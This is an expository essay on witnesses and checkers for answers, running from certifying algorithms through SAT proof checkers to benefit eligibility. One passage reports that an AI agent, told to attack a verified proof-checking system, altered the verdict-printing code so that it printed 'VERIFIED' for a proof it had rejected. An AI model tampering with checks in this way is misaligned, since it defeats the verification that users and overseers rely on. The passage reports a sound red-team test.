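# Which real-world requests admit cheaply checkable witnesses of a correct answer

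## What a witness is and how a checker uses it

In computer science, a witness is evidence that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm that the answer is correct without trusting whoever produced it. For example, the equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 is a witness that 8,051 is not a prime number. Settling the question from scratch is tedious, but checking the equation takes one multiplication. A checker is a program or simple procedure that takes the request, the answer and the witness, and accepts or rejects the answer. Some writers call a witness a "certificate". The idea matters more now that people bring legal, medical and financial questions to AI systems whose workings they cannot inspect. The clearest examples of what a question needs in order to have a witness come from mathematics and software, where the idea developed.

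Much of the modern work goes back to an error in LEDA (the Library of Efficient Data Types and Algorithms), a software library by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. One of its programs tested whether a graph is planar. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them, and it is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any two lines crossing. The program entered the library in 1991, after trials on a small number of graphs. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) recounts that in 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program called non-planar, along with a crossing-free drawing of it. They needed some days to find the bug. The underlying algorithm was correct and well known, but the code contained a mistake. Users had believed the program partly because they knew the algorithm was correct, and without a drawing they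 had no way to tell that the program's answer was wrong.

Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify each answer in a form its user can easily check. Their program already did this for "planar" answers by describing a crossing-free drawing. For "non-planar" answers, they used Kuratowski's theorem that every non-planar graph contains one of two small forbidden patterns: five points all joined to one another, or two groups of three points with each point joined to every point in the other group (extra points may sit along the lines). The repaired program shows the user the pattern. The first version to do this, in 1994, was much slower than the old test on large graphs, and a version as fast as the old test took longer to develop. The finished planarity module has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm "certifying" if it outputs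 a witness with every answer, and they know of more than a hundred such algorithms.

### Request, answer and witness

The checker receives the request x, the answer y and the witness w. It has to use the original x, which is easy to overlook. For example, if the request is to sort the numbers 9, 4 and 7, a checker that only tests whether the output is in ascending order will accept "1, 2, 3".

The greatest common divisor makes a good first example. The request is to find the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198, and the answer is 18. Anyone can confirm that 18 divides both, since 252 = 14 · 18 and 198 = 11 · 18. That shows 18 to be a common divisor, but 6 is a common divisor too, and nothing so far rules out one larger than 18. The witness is the pair of numbers 4 and −5, because

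18 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198.

If a number d divides both 252 and 198, then it also divides 4 · 252 and 5 · 198, and therefore their difference, which is 18. So no common divisor can exceed 18. Both tests are necessary. The number 36 equals 8 · 252 − 10 · 198, so it passes the equation test, but it does not divide 198.

Finding the 4 and the −5 takes a little more work than checking them. Euclid's method divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders: 252 = 198 + 54, then 198 = 3 · 54 + 36, then 54 = 36 + 18, and 18 divides 36 exactly, so 18 is the answer. Running the steps backwards gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 · 54 − 198 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198. The ordinary version of the method outputs only the 18, while the "extended" version also outputs the 4 and the −5.

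McConnell and colleagues describe the general case with three conditions. The precondition, φ(x), is what must be true of the input. For the divisor problem, x must be two nonnegative whole numbers, not both zero. The postcondition, ψ(x, y), is what must be true for y to be a correct answer to x, so it is the specification of the request. The witness predicate, W(x, y, w), is the test the checker runs. Whenever φ(x) and W(x, y, w) both hold, ψ(x, y) also holds.

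They add two requirements, which they deliberately leave informal. Checkability means that deciding whether W holds is trivial; for example, a short and obviously correct program can do it in time proportional to the length of its input. Simplicity means that the implication itself has an easy proof, like the one about d above, so the user can see why an accepted witness proves the answer correct. Each requirement rules out a trick that the other would allow. A program could give a complete log of its own computation as the witness. Replaying the log is routine, but the log proves the answer right only if the program is right, which was in doubt. Or one could define W to be ψ itself, which makes the implication trivially true, but the checker would then have to solve the original problem. They concede that where exactly to draw the line is a matter of taste.

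A witness may prove nothing if the input violates the precondition. For example, binary search looks up a number in a list by repeatedly halving the stretch where the number could be, and its precondition is that the list is in ascending order. If the number is absent, the witness is a pair of neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger, since in an ordered list the number would have to stand between them. Suppose the program is given the list 2, 5, 9, 7 and asked for 7. It looks at 5, moves right, looks at 9, moves left, and reports that 7 is absent because 5 and 9 are neighbours. The checker accepts this wrong answer, and the fault lies with whoever supplied the unordered list. What McConnell and colleagues call a strongly certifying algorithm avoids this problem. For every input, it proves either that the input violates the precondition or that the answer satisfies the postcondition,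 and it makes clear which of the two it has proved. Binary search cannot do this without losing its speed, because checking that a list is in order generally means reading all of it. Similarly, if a person describes a dispute or a symptom wrongly to an adviser, the advice can pass its check and still be wrong, and the fault lies with the description.

### Why the user need not know where the witness came from

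The other standard example is two-colouring a graph. The request is to decide whether each vertex can be coloured red or blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. For example, the vertices could be guests to be seated at two tables, with an edge between any two who must sit apart. In this problem, a "no" answer needs a witness just as a "yes" answer does.

Suppose a graph has six vertices, A to F, and the edges AB, BC, CD, DE, EA and CF. The algorithm colours A red and its neighbours B and E blue. It then colours C red from B, D red from E, and F blue from C, recording which vertex it reached each one from. When it goes through the edges, it finds that CD joins two red vertices. Tracing back from C (to B, to A) and from D (to E, to A) gives the closed loop A–B–C–D–E–A, which has five edges. This loop is the witness for "no", because colours must alternate along it, and after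 five steps A would have to differ in colour from itself. The checker confirms that the five edges belong to the graph, that they form a closed loop, and that their number is odd. Without the edge CD, the same run ends with a valid colouring (A, C and D red, the rest blue), which is the witness for "yes". The checker then looks at each remaining edge once to confirm that its two ends have different colours.

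It is a theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop. The user has no need of it. To accept the "no" above, one must understand only that an odd loop makes a two-colouring impossible, which takes a sentence. The theorem matters to the designer of the algorithm, who wants to be sure that a witness will always turn up. The gap between the two kinds of knowledge can be wide: the proof that a non-planar graph always contains one of Kuratowski's patterns is difficult, while the proof that a graph with such a pattern is non-planar is an undergraduate exercise. (Answers which deny that something exists, or claim that nothing better does, are seldom as easy to certify as in these examples.)

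It also doesn't matter how the witness was found. It can come from a lucky guess or a program full of errors, provided that the checker accepts it. Mehlhorn (2014) concludes in *Certifying Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, that a firm could keep its program secret and publish only the checker. McConnell and colleagues add that even if someone has tampered with the program, the user has a correct answer as long as the checker accepts.

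### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever witness comes with it. It is complete if every correct answer has some witness that it accepts. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck treat soundness as indispensable and completeness as desirable, and point out that a checker that rejects everything is sound.

"Casting out nines", a check long taught in schools, has the opposite failing, because it accepts some wrong answers. It checks a multiplication by adding up the digits of each number until one digit remains. For 47 · 38 = 1,786, the factors reduce to 2 and 2, whose product is 4, and 1,786 also reduces to 4, so the answer passes. Every correct product passes, so the method is complete. But the wrong answer 1,876 also reduces to 4 and passes. McConnell and colleagues show how to repair the method by replacing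 nine with a prime number drawn at random from a large enough range, which makes the chance of missing an error as small as one likes. The repaired method is still strictly unsound, but most people would accept the remaining chance of error.

Because the user relies only on soundness, an error in the checker is worse than an error in the program. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, report a checker error from LEDA's own literature. The task was to choose as many pairs of people as possible from a list of acceptable pairs, with nobody in two pairs. The published checker did not test whether anyone appeared twice. Mehlhorn says that until 2011 he answered the question "who checks the checker?" by saying that checkers are very simple. Since then he and his colleagues have used proof software to prove several checkers correct, which is feasible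 for programs of this size.

A rejection carries less information than an acceptance. It means that the answer or the witness is faulty, without showing which, so the user should treat the answer as unsupported rather than false. Completeness guarantees only that a witness exists, and finding it may be hard or impossible. Namjoshi and Zuck give the example of a program that eventually stops. The number of steps it takes is a witness, since one can run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. But Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide which programs stop, so no method can always supply the number.

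### NP, and P versus NP

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that a checker can test in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, and a witness is short if its length is bounded in the same way. For example, NP includes the question of whether a road network has a route that visits every town exactly once, with the route as the witness. The definition doesn't require "no" answers to have short witnesses, and for this question nobody knows a form of witness for "no" that is always short.

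P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time without a witness. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer itself. Whether everything in NP is also in P is the open P versus NP problem. If P equals NP, then whenever a short witness is easy to check, the "yes" or "no" is also easy to find, though "easy" here means in polynomial time, which can still be slow in practice. If the classes differ, some questions have "yes" answers that are easy to confirm but hard to find. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The University of Washington's *Review of Basic Computational Complexity* states Stephen Cook's theorem that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other question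 in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability, or for any other NP-complete problem, would therefore prove that P equals NP.

Witnesses are useful whether or not P equals NP. Greatest common divisors, planarity and two-colouring all have fast algorithms, but their answers can still be wrong, as the 1993 error in one of them showed. P and NP also describe how running time grows in the worst case as inputs get longer. Someone with one request of ordinary length wants to know how much work it takes to check this answer compared with finding it.

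### What "cheap" means

That comparison is the ratio of the time it takes to check an answer with its witness to the time it takes to answer the request without help. Both must be measured in the same unit, which may be computer time or the minutes of a qualified person. If a question would take a lawyer three hours to answer, and the lawyer can confirm a finished answer from its witness in nine minutes, the ratio is 0.05. The ratio leaves out the time spent producing the witness, since that falls on whoever answers, but it can be considerable. For planarity, McConnell and colleagues put the program's extra running time at a factor between two and ten.

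A checker is pointless if it takes about as long as solving the problem. Kompella and Adleman (1991) observe in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* that every problem a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which solves the problem again and compares the answers. They therefore require a useful checker to run much faster than any program for the problem itself. Namjoshi and Zuck object to comparing a checker with a particular algorithm, and would compare it with the time needed to test the bare answer without a witness. For a yes-or-no question the two standards are nearly the same, by an argument from McConnell and colleagues. Suppose a checker could confirm a bare "planar" or "non-planar" in a tenth of the time that the fastest planarity test takes. Running the checker on both answers and keeping the one it accepts would decide planarity in a fifth of the time, which contradicts the assumption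 that the test was the fastest. A bare "yes" or "no" is therefore never much faster to check than to work out, and any saving has to come from something supplied with it.

This argument doesn't apply to sudoku, because there are far too many possible grids to try one by one. According to Sakana AI, a research company that has built a test for AI models out of sudokus, champion solvers can spend hours on a hard puzzle before they place a single digit. A checker needs only a few minutes to look at the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes of a finished grid and compare it with the printed clues. The grid needs no separate witness, because it contains everything the checker needs. *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, uses sudoku as a prime example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve.

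Some answers take about as much work to check as to find. Wei's summary of the post, which OKX carries on its site, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Both the person adding them and the person checking the sum must work through 900 columns. A list of all the carried digits would not help much, because the checker would still have to visit every column. A problem can therefore be exactly specified and have a definite right answer without being easy to check.

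### Testing, program checking and verification

Testing runs a program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known and compares the results. As Edsger Dijkstra remarked, it can reveal errors but never their absence. LEDA's faulty planarity program, for example, had passed its tests. Good test results give some evidence of how often a program is right, but a witness lets a checker verify a particular answer, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand.

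Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's program checking also tests a particular answer, but usually without a witness. Their checker runs the same program on further inputs and looks for inconsistencies in the answers. In Blum's definition, as Kompella and Adleman give it, the checker must with high probability output "correct" if the program is right on all inputs, and "buggy" if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on this input but wrong on another, the checker may output either.

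Kompella and Adleman's checker verifies the remainder when a power is divided by a number, which is the main computation in RSA encryption. Suppose a program outputs 5 as the remainder of 3⁵ divided by 7. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and runs the program on 3² and 3⁷, getting remainders of 2 and 3. Since 3⁵ · 3² = 3⁷, the product 5 · 2 must also leave a remainder of 3, and it does. If the program had output 4 for 3⁵, the product would have left 1, exposing the error. This works only if the program is correct for most exponents, so the checker tests for that first.

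McConnell and colleagues see two main differences between their approach and Blum and Kannan's program checking. They require a witness, and they require the checker to be simple, whereas Blum and Kannan allow any polynomial-time checker. A further difference probably matters more for requests outside mathematics. Program checking needs an identity that relates the answer to other answers from the same program, and it is hard to think of an identity like 3⁵ · 3² = 3⁷ for a question about a tenancy or a drug dose.

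Verifying a whole program means proving that it gives a correct output for every permitted input. This gives the strongest guarantee but takes the most work. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line component of a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of expert work. Making a component for the same task produce witnesses took 200 additional lines and three weeks. Checking the witnesses guarantees a correct output only for runs that actually take place, which is all the person asking needs.

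In principle, a proof that a whole program is correct can serve as a witness. McConnell and colleagues show that any deterministic program that accepts every input and has a formal proof of correctness also has a certifying version that is about as fast. Its witness consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. They call the construction impractical, but it suggests that computation is rarely the obstacle to producing a witness. The theorem assumes a postcondition precise enough to appear in a formal proof, and Namjoshi and Zuck list as an open problem how to certify machine-learning models on tasks whose specification is inherently imprecise or incomplete.

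## Proving that nothing exists or that nothing is better

An example can prove a claim that something exists. A route that visits each of twenty towns exactly once proves that such a route exists, and a reader can check it by following its nineteen roads on the map. The claim that no such route exists is about every possible order of the towns, and there are about 1.2 billion billion of those, even counting a route and its reverse as one. A claim that something is the best also includes a claim that nothing better exists. "The cheapest plan costs 40 a month" means that a plan at 40 exists and that no plan below 40 does. A glance at the price list confirms only that the plan at 40 exists.

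People often want to confirm that something does not exist. A client wants to know that no court has decided the point the other way, a patient that two drugs do not interact, and a household that no cheaper tariff is available. A single contrary judgment, documented interaction or cheaper tariff would refute the answer, so an opponent with a motive to look for one can be useful. But failing to find one does not prove that none exists. If the alternatives form a short and complete list, checking every item is a proof, and checking nine tariffs takes a few minutes. However, the checker then does as much work as the answerer. For the drugs, no list would be complete, because the claim is about what happens in a body, and a database holds only the interactions that people have noticed and recorded.

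Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short witnesses that a checker can test in polynomial time. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to co-NP, because an assignment that makes the formula true proves the answer is "no". Nobody knows whether the "yes" answers to co-NP questions always have short witnesses too. If they did, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most researchers doubt. A proof that the two classes differ would also prove that P and NP differ, because NP and co-NP coincide if P equals NP. The same obstacle affects counting, since an unsatisfiable formula is one with exactly zero solutions. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) points out that nobody knows a short witness for the claim that a formula has exactly K solutions, and that such a witness would make NP equal to co-NP.

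These statements cover every formula or every road network, including the worst cases. A particular kind of problem may have enough structure for a "no" answer to have a short witness, as when a loop of odd length proves that a graph can't be two-coloured. For questions about money and resources, the most useful structure is linearity.

### Prices that prove a plan optimal

Suppose a saver has 10,000 to divide between two accounts. One pays 4% a year on at most 6,000, and the other pays 3% without a limit. Putting 6,000 into the first and 4,000 into the second earns 240 + 120 = 360 a year. That arithmetic is easy to check, but it doesn't show that no other split earns more, and there are too many splits to try them all.

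Let x be the amount in the first account and y the amount in the second, neither of them negative. The terms are x ≤ 6,000 and x + y ≤ 10,000. The witness is a pair of prices, 0.01 for the cap and 0.03 for the total. Multiplying each condition by its price and adding the results gives

0.01x + 0.03(x + y) ≤ 0.01 · 6,000 + 0.03 · 10,000.

The left side equals 0.04x + 0.03y, which is the interest on any split. The right side is 60 + 300 = 360, so no permitted split earns more than 360. Each price is the extra interest the saver would earn if the corresponding limit rose by 1. Raising the cap by 1 would let the saver move 1 from the 3% account to the 4% account and gain 0.01, while having 1 more to deposit would earn 0.03.

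A checker confirms that neither price is negative, that the multiplied conditions add up to at least the interest rate on each account, and that the right side equals what the proposed split earns. Prices of 0 and 0.04 would pass the first two tests, but their right side is 400, so they prove only that no split earns more than 400. In general, any valid prices give an upper limit on what a permitted split can earn, so no split can be better than one that earns exactly that limit.

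Problems like this, which maximise a linear quantity under linear conditions, are called linear programs. The duality theorem guarantees that whenever a linear program has a best solution, some set of multipliers proves that no other solution is better. Multipliers can also prove that no solution exists. If the saver insists on earning at least 400, combining the conditions with the same two multipliers gives 400 ≤ 360, which is false. A related theorem, Farkas's lemma, guarantees that such multipliers exist for every contradictory set of linear conditions.

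The guarantee fails when choices come in whole units. Suppose both accounts accept only blocks of 4,000. The saver's best option is then one block in each, which earns 280. But no prices on the two conditions can prove a ceiling below 360, because those conditions still permit the old split, which earns 360. Proving that 280 is the best takes an argument by cases. The prices also prove nothing about a third account left out of the problem.

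### A refutation in two steps

Arguments by cases are the business of satisfiability solvers, the programs that search for a setting which makes a logical formula true. Consider four clauses about two variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four of the clauses (1) "x or y", (2) "x or not y", (3) "not x or y" and (4) "not x or not y". *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses them to explain LRAT (linear resolution asymmetric tautology), a format in which solvers record proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable. The proof has two steps, numbered 5 and 6. Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. To check it, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 fail, so x must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true,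 clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

With x written as 1, the two steps appear in the file as "5 1 0 1 2 0" and "6 0 5 3 4 0". Each line gives the step's number, the new clause, a zero, the clauses cited, and another zero. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the citations, so its checker has to search for the clauses that produce the contradiction. An LRAT checker is simpler because it follows the citations in order instead of searching, but it still has to read the whole proof.

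With a few hundred variables instead of two, a proof can be enormous. In the best-known case, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem in 2016. The problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all get the same colour. A colouring exists for n = 7,824, and it fits in less than a kilobyte. None exists for n = 7,825, and the proof of this filled about 200 terabytes. Proofs of several gigabytes are now routine. The largest of 206 LRAT proofs that Philipp checked on a laptop was 4.6 gigabytes.

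### Checkers for solvers that nobody trusts

Philipp discusses how much software security relies on the result "unsatisfiable". Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into logical queries. It accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no input makes the program misbehave. If z3 finds an input that does, anyone can try it, but nothing in the result "unsatisfiable" shows whether it is correct.

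Philipp modified z3 to write a proof with each such answer and had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build checkers for the proofs. For each proof format, the agents wrote a specification, a checker and a proof of the checker's soundness in Isabelle, a system that accepts a theorem only if a small core program confirms every step. They then wrote a second, faster checker in Rust. A human reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the rest. For LRAT, one of the formats, the Isabelle specification has 26 lines and the Rust checker has 7,677.

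The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 pieces of software. This result is weaker than it looks, because the 20 pieces were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, and the proof format was built to cover them. The checking gives the user a reason to believe the answer but saves hardly any time. Certifying the queries and validating their translation took 1,345 seconds, and Verus had needed 1,405 to verify the same software. For another solver, clasp, which looks for sets of facts that satisfy given rules, two checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs. Those runs included 5,874 claims that no solution exists and 2,987 that a solution is the best.

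Philipp found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers by comparing established tools with the new checkers and with other independent tests. In its default configuration, the solver clasp reported "unsatisfiable" for a program with two solutions, and it declared a solution optimal when a better one existed. One proof checker accepted an empty clause with no cited justification, and so wrongly confirmed as unsatisfiable a formula that is true whenever its second variable is true. Another, drat-trim, read −010 in base eight, as −8, and so found a contradiction between two clauses about different variables.

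Sundance, a new solver, gave a wrong answer that no proof checker could have detected from the proof alone. Its input assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable", and wrote a correct proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, which was valid for the formula the checker received. As in the sorting example, the checker has to start from the original request, and here it must also read that request independently of the solver.

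A system can certify false claims even if its checker has been proved sound. When Philipp tried to get false claims past the whole system, the verified checker rejected all five false LRAT proofs, but other parts of the system had faults. One AI agent, instructed to attack, altered the function that prints the verdict so that, under a certain setting, the program printed "VERIFIED" for a proof it had just rejected. The altered program still passed verification because the soundness proof did not cover the printed text. In another case, two components read the same specially written symbol differently, and the system certified a false result. The agents' own tests missed this fault, which a separate reviewer found by constructing a counterexample.

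So with a verified checker, the user has to trust only the specification, the programs that read the input and print the result, and the tools that compiled them. That is a large improvement on trusting z3. But it depends on someone reading the specification and judging that it states what the user meant, and Philipp concludes that no tool can make that judgement.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

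In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted two hypotheses about how hard satisfiability is to solve. The first, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was put forward by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, in which each clause mentions at most three variables. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, and ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed c > 0. The second, its strong version (SETH), states that no algorithm stays substantially below 2ⁿ as clauses are allowed to grow longer. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm discovered by an internal Claude model, with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI's algorithm is described by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed clause length, it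 takes time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from smaller factors. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows extremely slowly but without limit.

Both algorithms count solutions. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't count the two halves separately. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two easy ones, whose counts multiply to 3 · 1 = 3. From that value and the line's slope, −2, one can work back to the count at T = 0, which is 5.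 Larger puzzles give curves of higher degree, and the hard part is choosing blends so that the puzzle nearly splits at enough values of T.

None of this affects checking a proposed solution, which still means reading each clause once. If solving becomes faster, the ratio of checking time to solving time rises and a witness is less useful. In practice the ratio has not changed. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the main theorem is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method that working solvers use. The algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem and some other famous NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

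When a correct algorithm finds that a formula has no solution, the record of its run proves it, and that record can't be longer than the run. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula therefore has a proof of subexponential length. The nondeterministic version of SETH (NSETH) is the hypothesis that, once clauses are long enough, no form of witness lets a checker confirm unsatisfiability in substantially less than 2ⁿ steps. *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) states it in terms of tautologies, formulas that are true under every setting. This is equivalent because a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation has no solution. The new algorithm confirms unsatisfiability in far fewer steps with no witness at all, so NSETH is false.

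Researchers had used NSETH to rule out certain hardness proofs. *Intersecting Dense Automata* (2026), for example, gives a witness scheme whose checker is faster than the best known solver for a problem about simple machines. If NSETH held, this scheme would rule out a standard way of showing that the problem is as hard as satisfiability. Arguments of this type can no longer rely on NSETH, though their conclusions may still be true.

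The new results don't guarantee short proofs of unsatisfiability. Even if the constant hidden in OpenAI's bound for formulas with few clauses per variable were 1, the bound for a million variables would be about $2^{269000}$ steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most hardness results based on ETH still hold, in slightly weaker form, under an older hypothesis that the new algorithms don't contradict. Under that hypothesis, the exponent can't fall to the input's length raised to a fixed power less than 1, such as 0.5 or 0.99. NP and co-NP may still differ. The new bound also doesn't shorten the proofs that solvers write. Mathematicians showed decades ago, without assuming any hypothesis, that some unsatisfiable formulas have only exponentially long refutations if every step is of the simple kind in the example with x and y. That limit doesn't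 apply to the new proofs because they record a different kind of computation.

### Checking a denial by asking questions

A denial can still take little computation to check if the checker may question whoever makes it. The sum-check protocol, which Goenka and Jhanwar build on, lets a checker verify the number of solutions of a formula this way. For example, the single clause "x or y" has three solutions. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, so its values over the four settings of x and y add up to 3.

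The prover first replaces x with T, sums over both values of y, and sends the result, T + 1. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to the claimed 3. The checker then picks a random number, say 5, where T + 1 equals 6. Now the prover sets x to 5, replaces y with T, and sends 5 − 4T. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6. The checker picks another random number, say 2, where 5 − 4T equals −3, and evaluates the original expression at x = 5, y = 2. The result is 5 + 2 − 10 = −3, which matches, so the checker accepts.

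A prover who falsely claimed four solutions would have to start with a different line, such as 2T + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the random number almost always leaves the prover with another false sum to defend. This continues until the checker computes the last value directly. Real versions use remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes the chance of a successful lie negligible. For 3-SAT, the checker's work grows only in proportion to the number of variables and clauses. The claimed count can be zero, so the same method can prove that a formula has no solutions.

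The prover does most of the computation, which takes about 2ⁿ steps with the standard method. Goenka and Jhanwar show how the October algorithms reduce this to $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for formulas with few clauses per variable, without changing what the checker does. The protocol needs a live exchange, because a prover who knew the random numbers in advance could prepare false answers to fit them. The claim must also have already been translated into a formula.

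### Whether checking is easier in general

Some people reject the idea that checking is easier than finding, and they cite programs that stop as a counterexample. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does. Similarly, someone can quickly multiply two secret primes to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, but a person who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has two.

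The comparison is lopsided because the person who made the object knows something that the checker doesn't. Passing that knowledge on removes most of the difference. For a product of two primes, for example, the primes are the witness. If a program comes without a convincing reason to believe that it stops, the person who asked for it can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Someone who wanted a heap of sand more than a metre high can likewise ask for a taller heap instead of measuring one that is barely over. For a fixed question, checking never has to take more work than answering, since the checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer. The counterexample refutes only the careless version of the claim, that any answer is easy to check in whatever form it arrives.

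The buyer of a piece of software wants to know that it has no security flaws, but a dishonest seller can hide one anywhere in it. A flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed to it, so the buyer can have other people or AI systems look for flaws. But finding and fixing flaws doesn't prove that none remain. There might also be flaws that a buyer would fail to recognise even when shown them. Few examples are known, but this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because they would tend to go unnoticed.

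Engineers often avoid having to prove a negative by restricting what they accept. It is difficult to show that an arbitrary web page is harmless, so many sites limit visitors' comments to text with a short list of permitted formatting marks. A simple program can check that a comment contains nothing else.

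## From a question in ordinary words to a claim a checker can test

A checker tests a formal claim, but people ask their questions in ordinary words. A mistake in getting from one to the other can leave a valid witness attached to a wrong answer. The solver Sundance made such a mistake when it ignored a withdrawn assumption and wrote a correct proof about the wrong formula. For a witness to settle a real question, five links have to hold:

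1. The facts that the user supplies are true and complete.
2. The rule is the right one and is current.
3. The translation of facts and rule into formal terms is faithful, meaning that it keeps their sense.
4. The inference from facts and rule to the result is valid.
5. The result answers what the user asked.

A checker usually covers only the inference.

### "Do I qualify for this benefit?"

Suppose a student with a four-year-old asks whether she qualifies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. She works 15 hours a week and earns 1,500 dollars a month. Under a much simplified version of the rules, a household of two qualifies if its income is at most 2,300 a month, and a student is excluded unless she works at least 20 hours a week or cares for a child under six. The answer is yes. Its witness is a short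 list: 1,500 is at most 2,300, and the child is four, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Anyone can check that in seconds. (The real rules also involve deductions, asset limits and work requirements, as *Due Process on Hold* (2026) explains.)

If she has a second job that she didn't mention, the list still passes, because 1,500 is still less than 2,300. States look for mistakes of this kind by auditing a random sample of households every month. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how auditors re-examine the files, interview people again and collect new information, then record the cause of each error. Some errors are visible in the file. If a caseworker mistyped the wages, for example, the entry won't match the pay stub. But while paperwork can show that the reported facts are consistent, it rarely shows that they are complete. Chohlas-Wood's simulation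 of AI review therefore assumes that a model can catch many errors like the mistyped wages but can't catch income from an undisclosed job, since the documents are unlikely to contain any trace of it.

The rule can be wrong too. The income limits change every October, so a calculation that uses last year's table may be valid but out of date. The rules also come in several layers, and any of them could be used. In California, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), caseworkers follow a state manual that turns federal and state requirements into detailed administrative rules. An answer that applies the manual correctly can still be wrong if the manual is wrong. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports a more basic error. An AI-written answer about whether a state may recover overpaid SNAP benefits from someone's unemployment benefits relied on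 a statute that deals only with child support.

A faulty translation would change the student's answer from yes to no. If the formal version included the exemption for 20 hours of work but omitted the one for young children, the program would exclude her because she works only 15 hours. The witness would still be correct under the program's rule.

People have been turning statutes into logic since at least 1986, when Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues published the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe a modern version, which their company sells. Language models write the formal rules from the source text, and a conventional program then applies them. The paper's argument for this approach concerns rules that have exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about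 an invented spacecraft statute, and it failed again in all ten reruns of each question it had missed. By April most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. The company's program matched the expected result in all 225 scenarios of the benchmark. Simpson and colleagues explain that this follows from executing the written rules exactly, so it is evidence about the inference, not about whether the rules match the law. They claim that the uncertainty has moved to the writing of the rules, where people can audit it.

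*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends auditing the rules by confirming that each requirement in the original text has at least one formal counterpart. That would catch the forgotten exemption, provided that the auditor lists each exemption as a separate requirement. Once the program is running, it cannot restore a condition that its author left out.

A correct "yes, you qualify" may not answer the student's question. She may want to know whether she will receive any money, and *Due Process on Hold* notes that many people whose applications fail because of a missed interview or a mistake on the form are eligible. Or she may want to know how much she would get and whether applying is worth an afternoon.

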